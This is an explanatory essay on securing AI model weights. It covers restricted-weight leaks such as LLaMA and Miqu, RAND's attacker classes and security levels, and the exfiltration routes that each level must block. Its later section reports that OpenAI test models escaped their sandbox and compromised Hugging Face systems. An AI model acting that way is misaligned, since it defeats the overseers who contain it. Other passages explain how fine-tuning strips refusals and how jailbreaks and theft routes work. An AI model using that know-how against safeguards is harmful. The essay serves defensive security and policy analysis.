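# Model weight security and whether withholding weights has any effect

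## What it means to withhold weights, and why security matters to it

Model weight security means protecting an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from being copied. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, consists of a very long list of these weights and a fixed recipe for combining them. During training, the model makes predictions about enormous amounts of text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve those predictions. The finished weights hold the model's abilities, both harmless and dangerous, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

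Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others withhold their weights for commercial reasons and sometimes for safety. A model that can break into computer networks or help design a virus could do great harm if misused, and a developer that keeps the weights can decide who uses the model and for what. It loses this control if anyone else gets the weights, whether that is one thief or the general public. The value of withholding weights therefore depends on how well the developer secures them.

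### A costly thing in a small file

The size of a model's file is the number of parameters (individual weights) multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. The largest of Meta's LLaMA models, which leaked in 2023, has 65 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 130 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end phone.

Models have grown a great deal since, but developers have also learned to store each parameter in less space. *Kimi K3*, the description that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published with its open-weight model of that name, gives 2.8 trillion parameters in a four-bit format. At half a byte each, these take up 1.4 terabytes, and the one-byte scaling factor that the format needs for every 32 weights brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the actual download at 1.56 terabytes; the remainder is presumably parts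 of the model stored at higher precision. Kimi K3 thus has 43 times as many parameters as the LLaMA model but takes up only 12 times the space. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the LLaMA file takes about 17 minutes to copy and the Kimi K3 file about three and a half hours.

RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation whose study of weight security most later work builds on, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who wants to rebuild such a model needs the computing power, the training data and the know-how. Someone who already has the weights needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model. The architecture, the recipe for combining the weights, is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. RAND priced the computing power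 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). At that price, GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

Running a frontier model still takes specialized hardware. According to *Kimi K3*, a page from the hardware rental company Vast.ai, one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips can run Kimi K3. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* reports that Moonshot, the model's developer, recommends at least 64 chips. Eight is probably the minimum for running the model at all, and 64 the minimum for serving many users quickly. A thief with only a laptop could therefore do little with stolen weights, but a company, a well-funded criminal group or a government agency could rent or buy the necessary hardware.

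The size of weight files also helps the defender. RAND points out that it makes unauthorised copying easier to notice and prevent, and that most people who use a model never need to read its weights, so a developer can put them behind an interface that answers queries and resists copying. Limiting outgoing traffic also slows copying. At one megabit per second, copying Kimi K3 would take about 144 days. A commercial developer cannot easily keep the weights offline, because paying customers expect the model to answer at any hour.

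### Ways of withholding, and ways of losing

The most common way to withhold weights is hosted access. Users send text to servers the developer owns or rents and get text back, while the weights stay on those servers. VentureBeat quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI said it offered outsiders its most capable models only this way and distributed the weights only to its partner Microsoft. Both companies therefore had to protect the weights.

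A developer can also share a model with approved users, with or without giving them the weights. Meta gave approved researchers the LLaMA weights, and each person who receives a copy is another possible source of a leak. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets vetted organisations use its strongest models to find and fix security flaws without handing over the weights, as The Next Web notes. Anthropic can close a partner's account if that partner proves careless.

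The most restrictive option is to keep a model for internal use only. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, and that the company had no plans to offer outside. Internal use removes the risk that a customer will trick the model into helping with an attack. It does less to protect the weights from theft, because a model in heavy daily use runs on networked machines that people and programs inside the company must be able to reach.

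Weights can be leaked by someone the developer trusted with them, who passes them on or posts them. They can also be stolen by someone with no right to them, through hacking, physical entry or insider access. A developer can prevent leaks by trusting fewer people with the weights, but to prevent theft it needs defences that the attacker cannot overcome.

Distillation copies a model's abilities without touching its weights. Someone asks the model a large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The practice is common and often legitimate. The signatories of a July 2026 industry letter, quoted in *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), defend it as a widely used technique. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants governments to crack down on its industrial-scale use by Chinese companies. He wrote that distillation takes far less computing power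 than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones, though not level with them. Anthropic has also warned that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Guarding the weights does nothing to prevent distillation, which requires only the answers the model is meant to give its users.

Unauthorised use of a model is a less serious loss than theft of its weights, because the developer can cut off access but can't switch off a stolen copy. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an access key that let them use Claude Mythos Preview, then among its most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the contractors had access to the model for about two weeks, that Anthropic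 contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing of it, and that nobody took any weights.

### What a copy allows

Research on open-weight models gives the fullest account of what a person can do with a model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) starts with the safeguards outside the model. Developers commonly run filters that block inputs and outputs that look dangerous, but a person who runs the model on their own machines can leave those filters off.

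Other safeguards are inside the weights. Training teaches a model to refuse certain requests, and a copy of the weights keeps these refusals. But a determined owner can soon remove them by fine-tuning, a short further round of training on examples the owner chooses. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned for this purpose. They write that fine-tuning on enough examples can remove any model's safeguards, and that protective techniques can at best make removal onerous.

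The holder of a copy also works unobserved. A developer that hosts its model can check who its customers are, look for suspicious patterns across many requests and ban offenders. It can also reverse an update. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, and it went back to the previous version. OpenAI can't recall downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A report on open weights by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that a developer can have the file removed from a distribution site, but people who have already downloaded it can keep sharing it.

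Safeguards on hosted models can also be bypassed, as both NTIA and Casper and colleagues acknowledge. Users get around refusals with cleverly worded prompts (jailbreaks), and some developers sell hosted fine-tuning, which customers can use to weaken the safeguards. Withholding weights therefore makes misuse harder but not impossible, even when the weights are perfectly secure. A jailbreaker has to keep finding prompts that work while the developer can detect and block them, whereas someone with a copy of the weights has to remove the refusals only once.

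Stolen and published models benefit different people. Casper and colleagues credit open release with allowing independent safety research, for instance on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Theft brings the public no such benefit unless the thief publishes the weights. Otherwise, the thief has a copy that researchers, competitors and defenders lack.

### Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic's 2026 releases show how much of a model's safety can lie outside its weights. In June the company released Claude Fable 5 to everybody but limited Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, because Mythos 5 would do security work that Fable 5 would not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published at launch, describes Fable 5 as having "the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5" with additional safeguards. Anthropic's 1 September *System Card* (2026)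 for the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also describes them as "sharing identical model weights".

The difference between the two products is a set of classifiers, which Anthropic's launch announcement describes as separate AI systems that check for misuse. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in early use. The safeguards seem to work well. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on the company's offensive hacking tests, and outsiders found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of attempts in a bug bounty, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

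None of these safeguards are in the weights. Someone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would have the weights of Mythos 5, with no classifiers, no fallback to Opus 4.8 and no record of what they asked. The model would still refuse some requests because of its training, but the thief could fine-tune those refusals away. The September document mentions that a "helpful-only" version, without any safeguards, exists during training, and someone who stole that version would not need to fine-tune it. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors with chemical and biological weapons.

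The shared weights have another consequence. Anthropic can limit Mythos 5 to a few dozen or a few thousand users as it likes, but the weights have to sit on enough servers to meet the general demand for Fable 5. A short list of approved users tells one little, then, about how exposed the file is. (The size of that file is unknown outside the company, since Anthropic does not publish the parameter count.)

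### The claim in two forms

A common argument in the debate over open weights is that developers can lose control of closed models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter already mentioned, states that relying solely on closed models "is not inherently safe", since they can be breached or misused, or can fail unseen. By early August, 235 companies had signed it. The claim is hard to deny, but it leaves open how much the risk of a breach reduces the value of withholding weights. There are two answers to examine.

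The strong claim is that withholding weights without securing them achieves nothing, because if capable attackers can take the weights, the developer might as well have published them. The weaker claim is that the benefit of withholding shrinks as the chance of losing the weights grows.

If an actor would do harm *h* with the weights, and has probability *p* of getting them even though the developer withholds them, then withholding reduces the expected harm from *h* to *p* × *h*. It therefore avoids (1 − *p*) × *h* on average, and the total for several actors is the sum of these amounts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a criminal group and a hostile state would each do 100 units of harm, and that the group has a 5% chance of getting the withheld weights and the state an 80% chance. Withholding then avoids an average of 95 units from the group and 20 from the state, or 115 out of 200.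 In this example the weak form is true and the strong form is false, even though the state will probably get the weights. The strong form can hold only if *p* is close to 1 for every actor who could do serious harm.

It could be close to 1 for all of them if the thefts are linked. If the state always posted what it stole, the criminal group's chance would also rise to at least 80%, and withholding would avoid no more than 40 units. The chances also depend on the developer's other policies. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic worries stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

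Withholding weights also loses benefits, including the research and competition that open weights would have allowed. A developer should weigh these losses against the harm avoided, and the losses may be greater long before *p* reaches 1. Someone who accepts only the weak form can therefore still conclude that a badly secured developer should publish a given model, or should not have built it.

Evidence on the strong form would come from the history of restricted weights, including how many got out, how soon, and whether they then reached everyone or stayed with whoever took them. A single restricted model that dangerous actors wanted and failed to get, for long enough to matter, would count heavily against it. Assessing the weak form requires estimates of *p* for different kinds of attacker, which RAND's scale of five security levels helps to supply, and some idea of which attackers would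 do the most harm. Both forms depend on time, since keeping a file safe for three years does little good if an equally capable model is free to download after six months. The record of thefts will always be incomplete, because copying a file leaves the original in place and an intelligence service that has stolen a model has strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

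## The 2023 LLaMA leak and other leaks of restricted weights

The best-documented leak of restricted weights is that of Meta's first LLaMA models. Meta announced them on 24 February 2023 for researchers who lacked the computers to train large models. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) lists models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. The licence allowed only noncommercial use, and Meta decided "on a case-by-case basis" which academics, officials, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could have the weights. Meta set these restrictions to prevent misuse, but it also believed that restricted access to large models had held back research on their biases and false statements.

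Applicants requested the LLaMA weights through a Google form. According to the instructions in Meta's code repository, *LLaMA*, Meta emailed approved applicants a download link, which they pasted into a short script. The script saved the files to their own machines, where only the licence restricted further copying.

### From application form to torrent

On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a torrent of the models on the anonymous message board 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. People who download a torrent fetch pieces of the file from one another, so the owner has no central server to shut down. Someone then filed a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on Meta's page for LLaMA. Its title advised Meta to "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", and it included the link to the application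 form. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* took this as a dig at the application process. The engineer Matthew Di Ferrante told The Verge that he had compared the leaked files with Meta's official copy and that they matched.

The leaker had left their own download link in the torrent. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), found it while waiting for a download that was going to take more than 16 hours. The link still worked and downloaded the weights directly from Meta at 220 megabytes per second. Presser publicised it, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes copying the weights to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads, and changed his script to download from the new copy. The four models totalled 235 gigabytes, according to his download page.

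Meta also sent takedown requests. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes one alleging copyright infringement, sent to the code-sharing site GitHub. The repository went offline, but the torrent stayed up. Meta did not deny the leak. Its spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as balancing responsibility and openness.

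The link probably allowed Meta to identify the leaker, since Presser believed that each approved applicant got a different one. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, proposed in its newsletter that developers deliberately mark every copy of a model, as film studios do with the copies they send to critics. Such marks may deter a recipient who fears getting caught, but they don't help retrieve a leaked file. The link that probably identified LLaMA's leaker also didn't make the leaked copy any less useful to everyone else.

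Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out in Normal Tech's *The LLaMA is out of the bag* that thousands of people had access to the model and that at least one of them was very likely to want to leak it. If each of *n* recipients independently has a chance *q* of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *q* is one in a thousand, the chance is about 1% with ten recipients, 63% with a thousand and 95% with three thousand. Vetting lowers *q*, but a developer that shares its weights with thousands of people would have to vet them extraordinarily well to make a leak unlikely.

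### The senators' questions

On 6 June 2023 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the senior Republican and the Democratic chair of a US Senate subcommittee on technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The letter, which Senator Josh Hawley's office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), calls the leak regrettable but predictable. The senators wanted answers to nine questions by 15 June:

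1. Had Meta assessed the risk that the weights would spread beyond the approved researchers? How many researchers had it approved, by what criteria, and with what safeguards against a leak? Whom had it consulted, and how had it weighed the risk against the benefit to research?
2. What had it done since then to limit the damage and to track where the model went?
3. What had it done during and after training to prevent abuse?
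4. Had it changed its policies on sharing models?
5. Had it considered letting researchers use the model through an interface or on Meta's own machines, and when did it think full access was necessary?
6. Did it have a policy on which models the public should not get, based for example on their abilities or their size?
7. How did it weigh the risks before releasing an advanced model, and would it publish its documentation, as OpenAI had for GPT-4?
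8. Had it trained LLaMA on its customers' data?
9. When did it use personal data for AI research?

The senators suggested hosted access as an alternative in their fifth question. Applicants would not have received the files, but hosted access would also have ruled out some of the research for which Meta had shared the weights. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of studying whether language models build an internal picture of the world, which a researcher can't determine from the outputs alone.

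### What people did with the weights

LLaMA was hard to use at first. Meta had not trained it as a chatbot, so it continued the user's text instead of answering questions, and early users complained about the results. Presser blamed the default settings in Meta's sample code, which let the model repeat itself endlessly. He got much better text after changing them.

Stella Biderman, who directs the AI research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing demands would be the main constraint on using LLaMA, but users quickly reduced them. The smallest model initially needed almost 30 gigabytes of graphics memory. Analytics India Magazine reported that within days people were running it on a single gaming card, and even on a desktop processor at several words per second. One user ran the largest model on a single rented data-centre chip for $1.50 an hour by storing each parameter in one byte.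 On 10 March, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which now underlies most software for running language models on one's own computer. An estimate of what a thief could do with stolen weights should therefore allow for such improvements, at least if the thief publishes the weights and thousands of enthusiasts work on them.

Commentators mostly predicted fraud and spam. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to "get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* also warned of disinformation, and suggested that with fine-tuning the model might explain how to build explosives or write malware. It quotes Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, who thought Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", with a model still relatively closed to the public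 but open to every malicious actor. He had a point, since the licence still bound companies that respected it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried more generally that because nobody knew everything such models could do, each one in wide circulation gave someone another chance to discover something dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan were sceptical about the risk of malicious use. Slightly weaker models had been free to download for years, and they knew of no documented case of malicious use outside a research study. They argued that writing lies is already easy, and that spammers struggle to find gullible victims, not to write emails. They proposed that people lower their estimates of the risk if no reports of malicious use appeared in the next few months.

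The senators sent their letter three months later, and they had every reason to list the harm that had occurred. They cited people who used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. They also cited Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford built on LLaMA and took down after it gave false and troubling answers, but Alpaca is poor evidence about the leak because Meta approved applicants like university laboratories. They reported that LLaMA would write a note posing as somebody's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do. They gave no actual cases of spam or cybercrime, writing only that such misuse was "easy to imagine".

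The documented harm up to June 2023 was thus slight, though some may have gone unnoticed because a fraudulent email does not show which model generated it. When a colleague raised the problem of detection, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that software can recognise machine-written text fairly well in bulk. That would expose large spam campaigns but might miss a few carefully targeted frauds.

The LLaMA leak raised *p*, the chance of getting the weights in the earlier formula, to almost 1 for anybody with a fast connection. The harm *h* stayed small because the model could not do much that was dangerous. Presser thought so too. When asked whether random people should experiment with nuclear weapons in their basements, he answered, "No, but we're not there yet." The mild aftermath is therefore weak evidence about how much harm other leaks would do, since *h* would be larger for a model as dangerous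 as Mythos 5.

On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, with up to 70 billion parameters. Its repository, *Llama 2*, describes the weights as accessible to "individuals, creators, researchers and businesses of all sizes". The leak may not have caused this release, since Meta had already presented the restricted release of LLaMA as part of its commitment to open science, and Fortune (2023) reported in March that the company would continue its open research practices. If Meta would have released Llama 2 anyway, perfect secrecy would have kept models of this kind from the public for less than five months, instead of the week that the restriction actually lasted.

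### Three more cases

The LLaMA leak shows that a developer cannot give weights to thousands of outsiders and expect them to stay restricted. Meta had sent the file to the leaker, so the case is not evidence that weights on a developer's own servers will get out. Vice described this as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary model, and contrasted Meta with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which offered only hosted access to their newest models. The other cases differ in how the weights got out.

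The leak of "Miqu" most closely resembles that of LLaMA. In late January 2024 a user named "Miqu Dev" posted a 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that it took prompts in the same format as the models of Mistral, a French developer, and that it came close to GPT-4 on one test. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model, VentureBeat reported. The copy carried a watermark, but this did not stop the employee. Mensch seems to have taken the leak lightly, since a comment under the post, apparently his, suggested only that the poster consider attribution. Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2, whose weights were already public, but The Decoder noted that in most early tests it equalled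 or beat the company's best open model. Only a handful of customers had received the model, so the leak suggests that limiting the number of recipients helps only if each of them controls its own staff.

The evidence on Llama 3.1 405B is weaker. According to NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM*, a user reported early on 23 July 2024 that the model had appeared on 4chan. The download was about 764 gigabytes, which is plausible for the real model, since 405 billion parameters at two bytes each occupy 754 gigabytes in the binary units that computers often display. NewBeeNLP suspects that somebody failed to make a Hugging Face repository private in time. The leak mattered little in any case, because Meta published the weights that same day, the release date given in Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*.

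Of the four, only NovelAI's developer had neither distributed the weights nor prepared to publish them. NovelAI is a subscription service for writing stories that added an image generator, a modified version of the open model Stable Diffusion, on 3 October 2022. Three days later the company announced that someone had broken into its GitHub repository and that its source code had leaked. The weights leaked too. In a takedown notice of 30 November, NovelAI's operator, Anlatan (2022), complained that a GitHub user was distributing "our model and development code" for the second time, and listed 23 further copies of the user's repository. NovelAI itself later published the weights of its oldest anime model for research and personal use.

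| Model | How the developer provided it | How the weights got out | Leak or theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model, October 2022 | Hosted access for subscribers | An intruder broke into the company's code repository | Theft |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Weights sent to approved applicants | Someone with an approved applicant's download link posted them | Leak |
| "Miqu", January 2024 | Weights shared with early customers | A customer's employee posted them | Leak |
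| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Open release planned | Probably a repository left public by mistake | Leak |

The NovelAI leak shows that hosted access alone is not enough to keep weights safe. It is less clear how far this case applies to larger companies. NovelAI was a young company with a new product, and an intruder who reached its code apparently reached its model too. Leading developers have far more money for security, but they also face more determined attackers.

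### Leading models that were only ever hosted

None of these four cases involves a leading model that its developer had kept entirely on its own or rented servers. AI companies have had other breaches. In March 2026 Anthropic published 500,000 lines of source code for its coding tool Claude Code through a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). That code is the program around the model, and nobody could use it to run Claude without Anthropic's servers. The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview in April could use the model but took no weights. The OECD's *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach* (2026) reports that a hacker exposed the source code and customer data of Suno, a hosted music generator.

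In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). They took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face did not at first know which model was responsible. Getting into such a company's systems is a large part, but not all, of the work of copying the models it stores.

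These incidents show that outsiders can get into AI companies and their suppliers. It is harder to know whether anyone has used such access to copy a leading model. No case has been confirmed, but how much we can infer from that depends on what a thief would do with the copy.

Anyone who posted the weights of GPT-4 or Claude on 4chan would attract attention at once. Users recognised miqu's origins within days, even though it was an old model with an unfamiliar name. Criminals who want money also have to advertise. *GitHub internal repositories exfiltrated via malicious VS Code extension*, published by ITPro, reports that when the hacking group TeamPCP took about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories in 2026, it claimed responsibility for the breach and offered the data for sale. The known cases are therefore mostly those in which someone wanted an audience or a buyer.

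A state that stole weights could run the model on its own computers, and it would not want to announce the theft because that would prompt the developer to find and fix the vulnerability. A developer that notices such a theft may also prefer not to tell the public. In January 2024, a thief took source code from The New York Times after the newspaper accidentally exposed a password or similar credential. The Times said that it had quickly identified the problem, but Silicon Republic's *New York Times source code leaked on 4chan after GitHub breach* reports that it confirmed the breach after the thief had posted the files.

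As a hypothetical example, suppose someone initially thinks it 50% likely that a state has stolen a certain model, and that such a theft would have had a 10% chance of becoming public by now. If nothing has become public, the estimate should fall to about 47%. If the thief wanted to publish or sell the weights, the chance of the theft becoming public might be 90%, and the same silence would lower the estimate to about 9%. The lack of a known case is therefore fairly good evidence that a leading hosted model has not reached the general public, but very weak evidence that no government has a copy.

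## Attackers and the five security levels for model weights

An estimate of *p* for a state therefore has to start from what its hackers can do and what defences they would face. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, provides the usual framework. It sorts attackers into five classes by their resources, lists 38 routes to a model's weights, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level should stop one class of attacker and all the weaker ones.

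RAND based the framework largely on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It offered the levels as a rough guide, not a formal standard, but they have become a common measure. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times story that places both companies at or just below SL3. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's later study of how to protect research ideas, uses the same five classes of attacker.

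### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each sets a rough upper limit on the resources available to a single operation, so an experienced hacker who tries the same trick on thousands of companies at once counts as an amateur.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Routes with at least a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | 0 of 38 |
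| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | 2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | 13 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by capable states | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | 18 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | 29 |

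The last column comes from a table in which Nevo and colleagues combined the experts' opinions into a score from 1 to 5 for each route and attacker class. A score of 4 means a 60–80% chance of success, and a 5 means more than 80%. The experts imagined an average technology company with SL1 protection and counted a route as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more work remained. The column is therefore useful for comparing attackers but does not forecast how often they would steal weights from an AI developer.

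OC3 includes crime syndicates, which have skilled hackers but no inside access, and disgruntled researchers, who may be poor hackers but already work with the weights. RAND put them together because defending against either takes a similar investment.

Governments appear in two classes, OC4 and OC5. RAND estimates that the top countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. At the full budget these would cost about $1 billion, which is plausible, since the US Department of Defense alone allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020. OC5 covers only the most capable states' few highest-priority operations. The same government can therefore move from OC4 to OC5 operations against a developer because the developer's model has become more valuable.

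The budgets understate what states can do, because states can also reuse tools and access built up over decades, give their agents legal cover, and intercept communications. RAND mostly had foreign governments in mind, and notes that a developer will have a much harder time if its own country's intelligence services operate against domestic targets.

### Nine categories of attack

RAND groups the 38 routes into nine categories and reports that attackers have already used the vast majority of them in the real world. Four categories cover ordinary hacking:

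- **Running unauthorised code.** Attackers exploit a software flaw to make a company's machines carry out their commands. The WannaCry ransomware did this to 200,000 computers in 150 countries.
- **Compromising credentials.** They guess, find or trick someone into revealing a password or key, as in the theft of The New York Times' source code.
- **Undermining the access control system.** They attack the mechanism that decides who may enter, for example through a weakness in its encryption.
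- **Bypassing the main defences.** They look for a badly configured server, or for another copy of the weights in a less secure place.

The other five are less familiar, at least to most companies:

- **AI-specific attacks.** These include flaws in machine-learning software and prompts that cause a model's server to run code. RAND also counts distillation here.
- **Nontrivial access to data or networks.** Attackers tap communications, pick up signals that equipment gives off, or reach networks that have no outside connection. The Stuxnet worm got into Iran's nuclear programme even though the computers it was after were not on the internet.
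- **Physical access.** This ranges from planting a small device to an armed break-in or a military takeover.
- **Supply chain attacks.** Attackers compromise a company's equipment, the outside code it uses, or a vendor that holds its information.
- **Human intelligence.** They bribe or blackmail employees, or get their own people hired.

An insider can take a lot of material. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a conference talk on protecting data centres, gives the example of an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about its chip designs.

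Real operations often combine routes. In Operation Aurora, attackers used targeted phishing messages to run their own code inside Google and other leading American companies, and stole trade secrets. A defender has to guard every route, because one open route can be enough for a thief. Better software doesn't stop an engineer from taking a bribe, so a developer's security level is roughly that of its weakest category.

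The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about spies, suppliers, physical access and what states can do. RAND suspects that its scores for the most capable attackers are too low, because many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the public never learned of the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew about.

### What each level adds

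Each level requires all the measures of the levels below it. This table lists the main additions at each level and, where RAND specifies it, the number of independent layers of defence.

| Level | Should stop | Main additions | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Regular software updates, a second login factor, access logs, a cloud provider's data centres | – |
| SL2 | OC2 | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, a record of every copy, staff training, outside security reviews | – |
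| SL3 | OC3 | Few storage places, software interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people for sensitive actions, an insider-threat programme, attacks by an elite test team | 2 |
| SL4 | OC4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, audited hardware, integrity tests for employees | 4 |
| SL5 | OC5 | A completely isolated network, supervision of everybody with access, protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, extremely reliable or in-house suppliers | 8 |

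SL1 and SL2 consist mainly of good practice that any technology company could follow, and the experts largely agreed on them. SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. From SL3 upwards, the defender has to assume that an attacker already has some unexpected access or ability, so the aim is to limit what anyone inside can do and to ensure that no single failure exposes the weights.

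Higher security levels use more layers of defense because each added layer lowers an attacker's chance of getting through them all. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through any one layer and the layers fail independently, two layers reduce the attacker's chance to 9%, four to just under 1%, and eight to about one in 15,000. Real layers are never quite independent, since a single corrupt administrator or a flaw in a shared component may open several at once.

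Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the processor, so even someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read them. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although the technology was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

RAND thought that developers could take most of the urgent steps within about a year if they made them a priority. Most of these steps belong to SL3, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access, but they also include confidential computing, which RAND considered harder. It suggested that developing and deploying the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take five years. Reaching SL4 would presumably take somewhere in between. RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and expected developers to need help from the national security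 community.

### The step from SL3 to SL4

Moving from SL3 to SL4 means defending against a state instead of a criminal gang, and several things become harder at the same time.

States know about more software flaws. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. The experts gave an OC3 attacker a 20–40% chance of succeeding with a ready supply of zero-days, and an OC4 attacker 60–80%. RAND uses OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, to show how common serious flaws are. In nine years people reported 21 high-severity flaws in it, and capable attackers often find such flaws years before anyone reports them. Because a zero-day has no fix to install, a developer at SL4 has to let so little software touch the weights that its staff can examine all of it, often by hand. It also has to expect that some of its defences will fail anyway.

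States are also better at placing spies inside companies. The experts thought a criminal group had at most a 20% chance of getting its own candidate hired, against 40–60% for a standard state operation and more than 80% for a top-priority one. SL4 therefore has to guard against applicants who were never loyal to the company, as well as the employees who turn against it, whom SL3 already covers. RAND's measures for this level include occasional integrity tests for staff and vetting of investors, who could use their influence to gain access.

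The scores for getting past physical access controls rise in the same way. Supply-chain attacks are a partial exception, since criminals already have a 60–80% chance of success and states do only somewhat better. But a state may have tampered with the hardware, so RAND calls for critical protections built into specialised hardware and a source-code audit for all hardware in staff devices.

These measures reduce productivity. Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless a developer cut the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. Letting researchers work through restricted interfaces would ease the conflict between security and productivity, but would make it harder for them to try new things with the model.

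A model that serves customers must also stay connected to the outside world. SL4's hardware limit on outgoing data relies on answers being much smaller than weights. A service that produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, has to send out 4 megabytes a second. A thief who could secretly use all of that capacity would need four and a half days to copy Kimi K3. If the model produced a thousandth as much text and the developer set the limit accordingly, the copy would take more than 12 years. The limit therefore protects a lightly used internal model much better than a popular product. This may help explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about the limit. Some called it incredibly useful, while others called it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

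### What SL5 would require

SL5 has received much attention since 2024. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project with about 100 technical participants, wants American AI companies to be able to reach SL5 soon after they decide they need it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the target as three to six months. The institute expects that, on the current path, AI will be able to automate AI research before anyone has reached SL5.

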